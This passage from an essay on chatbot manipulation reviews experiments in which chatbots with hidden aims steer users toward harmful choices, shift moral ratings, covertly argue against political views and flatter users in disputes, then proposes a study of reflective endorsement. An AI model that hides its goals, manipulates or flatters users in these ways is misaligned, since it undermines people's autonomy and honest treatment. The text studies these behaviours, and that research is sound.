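A user who says goodbye clearly wants to leave, but users rarely state their wishes that plainly, so a company has to rely on ratings for most conversations. If Lena gives her chatbot a thumbs-up every evening, she may welcome its influence, or she may not have noticed it.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions to make with the help of an AI agent. Some participants made decisions about money, such as which product to buy, and others made emotional decisions, such as how to respond to a conflict. Each decision had one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. The harmful products didn't exist, were excessive, or would make the buyer dependent on them. In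 the emotional decisions, the harmful options were avoiding the problem, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after they talked to the agent.

There were three agents. One just tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of moving the participant toward a harmful option. The third had a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics for pursuing it.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
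|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switches to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: people who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Money: people who mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: switches to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: people who found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotions: people who mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

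(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures.)

In the emotional scenarios, people rated the neutral agent and the agent with only a hidden aim about equally helpful, although the second led to harmful switches more than three times as often. A developer who compared only the helpfulness ratings would have missed this difference.

The figures for ulterior motives probably understate how many people were suspicious, because Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives and counted only participants who brought them up. In the emotional scenarios, the differences between the agents on this point could be due to chance. The decisions were also hypothetical, which gave participants less reason to be wary.

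Susser and his co-authors hold that manipulation succeeds only if the target stays unaware of it. The financial scenarios don't fit this well. About eleven people suspected the agent that used tactics and about five suspected the agent that didn't, out of roughly 39 in each group, yet the two agents did about the same amount of harm. The groups were small, and the tactics may have been persuasive enough to offset the suspicion they aroused, but nothing in the results suggests that being suspicious protected anyone.

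Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment on moral judgements, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. For another four acts, they talked to a control chatbot that avoided moral questions.

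Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating of the acts that the chatbot had excused fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and to 6.8 by the time they returned. In the 26 cases where it could argue for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the control acts hardly moved. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out a statistical effect, in which people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle, so this effect would have moved ratings in the same direction.

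Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence, but this doesn't follow. People often like a co-worker who is openly trying to change their minds, and nobody asked the participants whether the chatbot had tried to change theirs. The result does show that a company couldn't have told from the chatbots' popularity which one was changing people's moral judgements.

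### What happens when users learn the aim

In these two studies, the researchers didn't reveal the chatbot's aim while people could still use the information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested what happens when users know the aim from the start. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and all the participants knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. A third saw no further notice. Another third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions to argue for a particular position, persuade with facts and evidence, and hide its goal.

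The chatbot was the same for everyone. It moved people 12.6 points toward the policy on a 100-point scale without a notice, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label probably made no difference because 98% to 99% of participants in every group, labeled or not, knew they had been talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. The rule is reasonable, but Lena wouldn't learn from it that the developer wants her to ring her sister.

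These results give some support to definitions based on hiddenness. Strudler's condition for manipulation is that an influence works only because the target is unaware of how it works. About half of the effect here depended on people not knowing the chatbot's instructions. But the other half remained when people fully knew them, so if the chatbot was still manipulating people, hiddenness can't be the explanation. Perhaps it was persuading them with good arguments. We can't tell from the experiment, because people who learn that someone is trying to persuade them may also start to discount sound arguments.

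Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed kind of disclosure in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their interface, DISARM, highlights manipulative wording in a chatbot's replies, names the tactic and explains what hidden incentive it may serve. In an experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who had the interface changed their beliefs 78% less than those who didn't, and considered the chatbot less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned.

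In an earlier round of interviews, one person said that the labels had clarified "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". This person had noticed the influence but not the method. Anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence has to say what must be hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* lists three candidates: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, and the way the influence was generated. If hiding the last is enough, any AI-written message that isn't labeled as such is manipulative, even a reminder to renew a passport.

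### Eight weeks of covert argument

The hidden-influence view might seem to imply that we should most fear the influences we don't notice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion on the same issue. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it regularly in daily life. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per relevant session.

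After eight weeks, these users' views had moved 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) toward the chatbot's position. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view. Their views moved 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points, while the covert campaign would have changed it by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

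Covert argument did badly partly because users saw so little of it. After five weeks, only a third of them had come across basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw it mentioned. Among people who did see the chatbot argue for its assigned side, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. But a covert mention was typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, while the open chatbot wrote 212 words directly about basic income. So the experiment doesn't show that hiding an influence weakens it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot the same, changed only what people knew, and found that hiding its aim made its influence stronger.

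Both results can be true. A hidden aim makes a given argument more effective, but a company that wants to keep its aim hidden has to argue less often and more briefly. Velez and colleagues haven't refuted the hidden-influence view, because it doesn't predict how strong an influence will be, but they do give a reason not to treat hiddenness as a measure of danger.

The covert campaign was slightly noticeable. On a five-point scale, its users rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher for bias than people whose chatbot had no such instruction. A difference of 0.13 is equivalent to 13 people in 100 raising their answer by one point while the rest keep theirs the same. The covert group trusted the chatbot as much as other users and used it about as often, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They also knew that they were in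 a study and might come across persuasive material, so ordinary users might notice even less.

Most of these voters were protected because basic income rarely comes up in conversation, which left few openings to steer them. Lena wouldn't have that protection, because she talks about her break-up every evening, and a chatbot steering her toward her sister would have an opening every time.

### Where ratings and labels disagree

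Comparing users' approval directly with an evaluator's judgement requires both for the same conversations, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing them. It used a privacy-preserving automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the potential to *disempower* people, defined as leaving them with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. This standard is target-centred, since it measures people's judgements and actions against their own values. It is broader than manipulation because a user can hand over a decision without anyone trying to take it from her.

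Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users, for example, repeatedly asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and seem to have sent what it wrote.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a higher share of thumbs-ups than usual. Sharma and colleagues suggest that ratings may capture what people like in the moment rather than what is good for them in the long run, or that people may really want to defer to someone else. Both explanations could be right. People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't.

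Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users came to agree with the evaluators. We don't know how many of the users who gave a thumbs-up would also have come to regret it, since most people don't come back to tell a chatbot how things turned out.

A second comparison concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The 11 language models they tested told the writer that they weren't at fault in 51% of cases on average.

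The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI's verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows how the groups with a sycophantic AI differed from the others.

| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
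| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more. Some called it "objective" or "fair", and such descriptions were about equally common in both groups.

The comparison chatbot in the experiment on real conflicts wasn't balanced, because its instructions were to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and unjustified, whatever the user had done. No outsider had judged these conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. Some participants were probably in the right, and the sycophantic chatbot gave them the better answer. So the experiment shows that a chatbot's slant affects how people see their own quarrels and that they prefer a slant in their favour, but it doesn't show that those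 who heard they were right ended up with worse judgement. The experiment with imagined disputes supports that conclusion better, at least for anyone who accepts the forum's verdict.

The people who discussed a real conflict rated the chatbot before the researchers explained the experiment, so those who had the sycophantic version approved of it without knowing that it had been instructed to take their side. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may change once people can see the sycophancy, much as we stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere.

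### How people use the word

Users and evaluators may also disagree because they mean different things by "manipulation". According to Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, only a series of studies by Osman and Bechlivanidis had directly examined what ordinary people understand by the term. Those studies found that people's views about how serious manipulation is, and how much effect it has, vary with the context. Klenk adds that ordinary judgements sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions, and that people aren't deeply troubled by some everyday manipulation, such as certain advertising tactics.

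In the more recent disclosure experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who had seen only the AI label. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, though they weren't noticeably angrier. If people used "manipulative" for whatever is hidden from them, we would expect lower ratings from this group, because the instructions were no longer hidden from them. A defender of the hidden-influence view could reply that the instructions included an order to conceal the goal, and that people were condemning the attempt.

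That reply is plausible here, but it doesn't cover the farewells of companion apps, where people rated lines such as "No, you're not going" as highly manipulative even though they conceal nothing. People seem to use the word "manipulation" for both concealment and open pressure. This is roughly what we would expect from Cohen's cluster of criteria, and it is a problem for anyone who defends a single-feature definition by appealing to ordinary usage.

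Ordinary usage alone can't settle what counts as manipulation, though. Klenk imagines an AI system that convinces its users that bypassing their reason and leading them into mistakes are legitimate forms of persuasion. If we defined manipulation as these users do, the system would no longer count as manipulating them, simply because it had changed their views.

### Two unreliable witnesses

A user's approval is open to doubt because she may not have noticed the influence, or the influence may have taught her to approve of it. These doubts may not be enough reason to listen to the evaluators instead.

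But evaluators can also misjudge an influence, calling it manipulative only because they think the user made a foolish choice. Suppose Lena turns down a promotion after talking it over with her chatbot, because she wants her evenings free. An evaluator who cares a lot about careers may search the conversation for signs of manipulation. If she had accepted after a very similar conversation, the same evaluator might have said the chatbot gave good advice.

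Users may be right to approve of some things that these studies treat as harmful or potentially disempowering. Sabour and colleagues counted venting as a harmful way to deal with an emotional problem, but many people who have complained to a friend about their boss would disagree. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message word for word may be giving up her own voice, or she may be doing what people do when they buy a card with a poem in it. Sharma and colleagues claim to measure only the potential for disempowerment, and say that deferring to someone else isn't in itself a problem.

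Sabour and colleagues have a good answer to the objection because they gave their agents a hidden aim. Even if a participant was right to prefer venting, the agent was steering her toward it for reasons it didn't reveal. An evaluator who can point to something like this doesn't need to rely on the quality of the choice. Definitions that focus on process, such as the one behind the DeepMind study, are meant to keep evaluators' attention on how the person was influenced, but applying them still requires judging how well someone has reasoned.

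A transcript alone often isn't enough to judge whether a speaker was manipulating someone. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation. An evaluator who doesn't know why the speaker said it may instead judge it by whether she likes the result.

It is also odd to ignore users in order to protect them from manipulation. Sunstein objects that manipulation displaces people's own choices and fails to respect their autonomy. An evaluator who decides that Lena's choice can't really be hers, and persuades the developer to steer her away from it, risks doing both to her.

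Lena knows better than anyone what she wants from her evenings and whether a reminder about her sister feels like kindness or nagging. She can't see the chatbot's instructions, how its tone has changed over three weeks, or how other people responded to the same replies. Evaluators can find these things out, but they can't tell from a transcript whether she minds. Neither has special authority on whether she ought to feel guilty about her sister, which depends on what happened between the sisters.

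### Asking again after full disclosure

If the evaluator has information that the user lacks, the evaluator can share it and ask her again whether she approves. This test of reflective endorsement is attractive as a tie-breaker because it addresses the problem that users don't notice manipulation, and it leaves the verdict to the user rather than to the evaluator's opinion of her choices.

How much Lena's considered verdict counts depends on the definition. On a target-centred account, it is about the best evidence we could have of her own ideals. It is much less relevant on the hidden-influence view, because her approval of an influence in April doesn't change the fact that she didn't know about it in March and couldn't easily have found out. On an objective account, she could be wrong even after full disclosure, for instance if she endorses a chatbot that made her feel more guilt than she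 has reason to.

We could say that endorsement settles whether the user has a complaint, which is a separate question from whether the system is manipulative. Klenk asks whether consent can make manipulation permissible, and mentions health assistants that use manipulative tactics on people who chose to use them. Suppose a man signs up for one knowing that it will respond to his takeaway orders by telling him he should be ashamed of himself, and a month later he still thinks it was worth it. We may still want to call its messages manipulative, but it is hard to say that it has wronged him.

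That answer works only if his approval is independent of the influence, but the shaming itself may have convinced him that he deserves it. The same difficulty arose for the view that a person's final preferences should decide. Full disclosure doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty, because someone can learn exactly how an influence changed her and still judge it by the values it gave her.

Disclosure can also push people the other way. DISARM told its users that the chatbot's tactics were manipulative, and they unsurprisingly thought less of the chatbot afterwards. Some of that change came from new information, but some may have come from the word "manipulative". The developer of Lena's chatbot might instead write a disclosure that describes three weeks of cooling as "supporting your independence", and both descriptions could be accurate in every detail.

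It is also unclear what would count as fully disclosing a trained model's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr wrote their chatbot's instructions, so they could show them to people. But if a chatbot learned from millions of ratings to mention Lena's sister, nobody can give Lena a comparable account of why it did so tonight. The developer can tell her what it rewarded in training and how the replies affected other users.

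A user can approve of a chatbot's influence only on their own behalf. If a sycophantic chatbot convinces a man that he owes his wife no apology, he may be delighted with it even after he learns that it was instructed to agree with him. But his wife also has a complaint, and his approval doesn't resolve it.

For these reasons, a user's disapproval should count for more than her approval. If she learns in neutral terms how a chatbot influenced her and objects, that is strong evidence that she has reason to resent how she was treated, because the influence could have led her to approve but didn't. Approval is weaker evidence, since the influence may have produced it. Researchers could measure how much weaker it is.

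### A study that would test it

The study needs an influence that is harmless whichever way it steers people, because some participants won't know about it for a while. How people spend their evenings is a suitable subject. The researchers could recruit adults who already use a chatbot most evenings, excluding anyone in distress, and have the chatbot steer half of them toward phoning a friend and the other half toward a hobby they enjoy alone.

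Participants would first agree that the chatbot might try to influence how they spend their evenings, without being told in which direction or by what method. They would also say what they wanted from their evenings and how acceptable they found several methods of influence the researchers described. This would record their standards before the chatbot could change them.

For four weeks, the chatbot would use one of three methods:

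- *Open argument.* It says what it is trying to do and gives its reasons.
- *A nudge.* Whenever it lists things to do in the evening, it puts the favoured activity first.
- *Indiscriminate praise.* It praises every plan that includes the favoured activity, however poor the plan is.

The study would have seven groups, one for each combination of the three methods and two directions, plus one that used the chatbot with no steering. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, for example, 60% approval in one group and 70% in another, the researchers would need about 353 people in each group. With 360 in each, the study would need 2,520 people, fewer than Velez and colleagues recruited.

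The questions would then come in a fixed order:

1. Participants rate the chatbot, as they would in an ordinary customer survey, and say whether they think it was trying to influence them.
2. They read the instructions it followed, the replies these affected, and how much the method changed what people did on average. A random half read a version that calls the method manipulative, and the other half read a version without the word.
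3. Three days later, they say separately whether they approve of the result and of the method, and whether they would have agreed to it in advance. They can also choose to leave the steering on for another two weeks or turn it off.
4. They judge the same method used in the opposite direction. The unsteered group reads the same disclosures and judges both.

The fourth step tests whether an influence produces its own approval. Suppose 70% of the people the chatbot nudged toward their friends approve of that nudge, but only 50% of the people it nudged toward a hobby approve of the nudge toward friends. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the 20-point difference must come from what happened during the four weeks. Some of the difference could be legitimate, since people who have experienced a nudge know better than others how little it bothered them. But experience would be a less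 likely explanation if people who hadn't noticed the nudge, and whose evenings hadn't changed, also approved more of the nudge they had received.

The second step would show how much the wording of a disclosure matters. If approval of the nudge fell from 65% to 40% when the disclosure used the word "manipulative", reflective endorsement would depend too much on wording to serve as a tiebreaker. A drop of only two or three points would be reassuring.

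Evaluators need to be tested too. One panel would label the conversations without learning what the user did afterwards. A second panel would read the same conversations with one of two randomly assigned endings, in which the user either has a pleasant evening with a friend or misses a work deadline because she was on the phone. If evaluators found the conversation more manipulative when it ended badly, they would be judging her choice rather than the chatbot's influence, and the size of the difference would show how far to discount their labels.

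The group that received indiscriminate praise would probably be the most informative. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that they would rate the chatbot highly in the first step. If most of them turned the praise off three days after learning that it didn't depend on the quality of their plans, their earlier ratings would be poor evidence that they had approved of the praise. If most of them kept it on, had said beforehand that they wouldn't mind, and judged it the same way in both directions, an evaluator who still objected on their behalf would have to explain what those users had missed.
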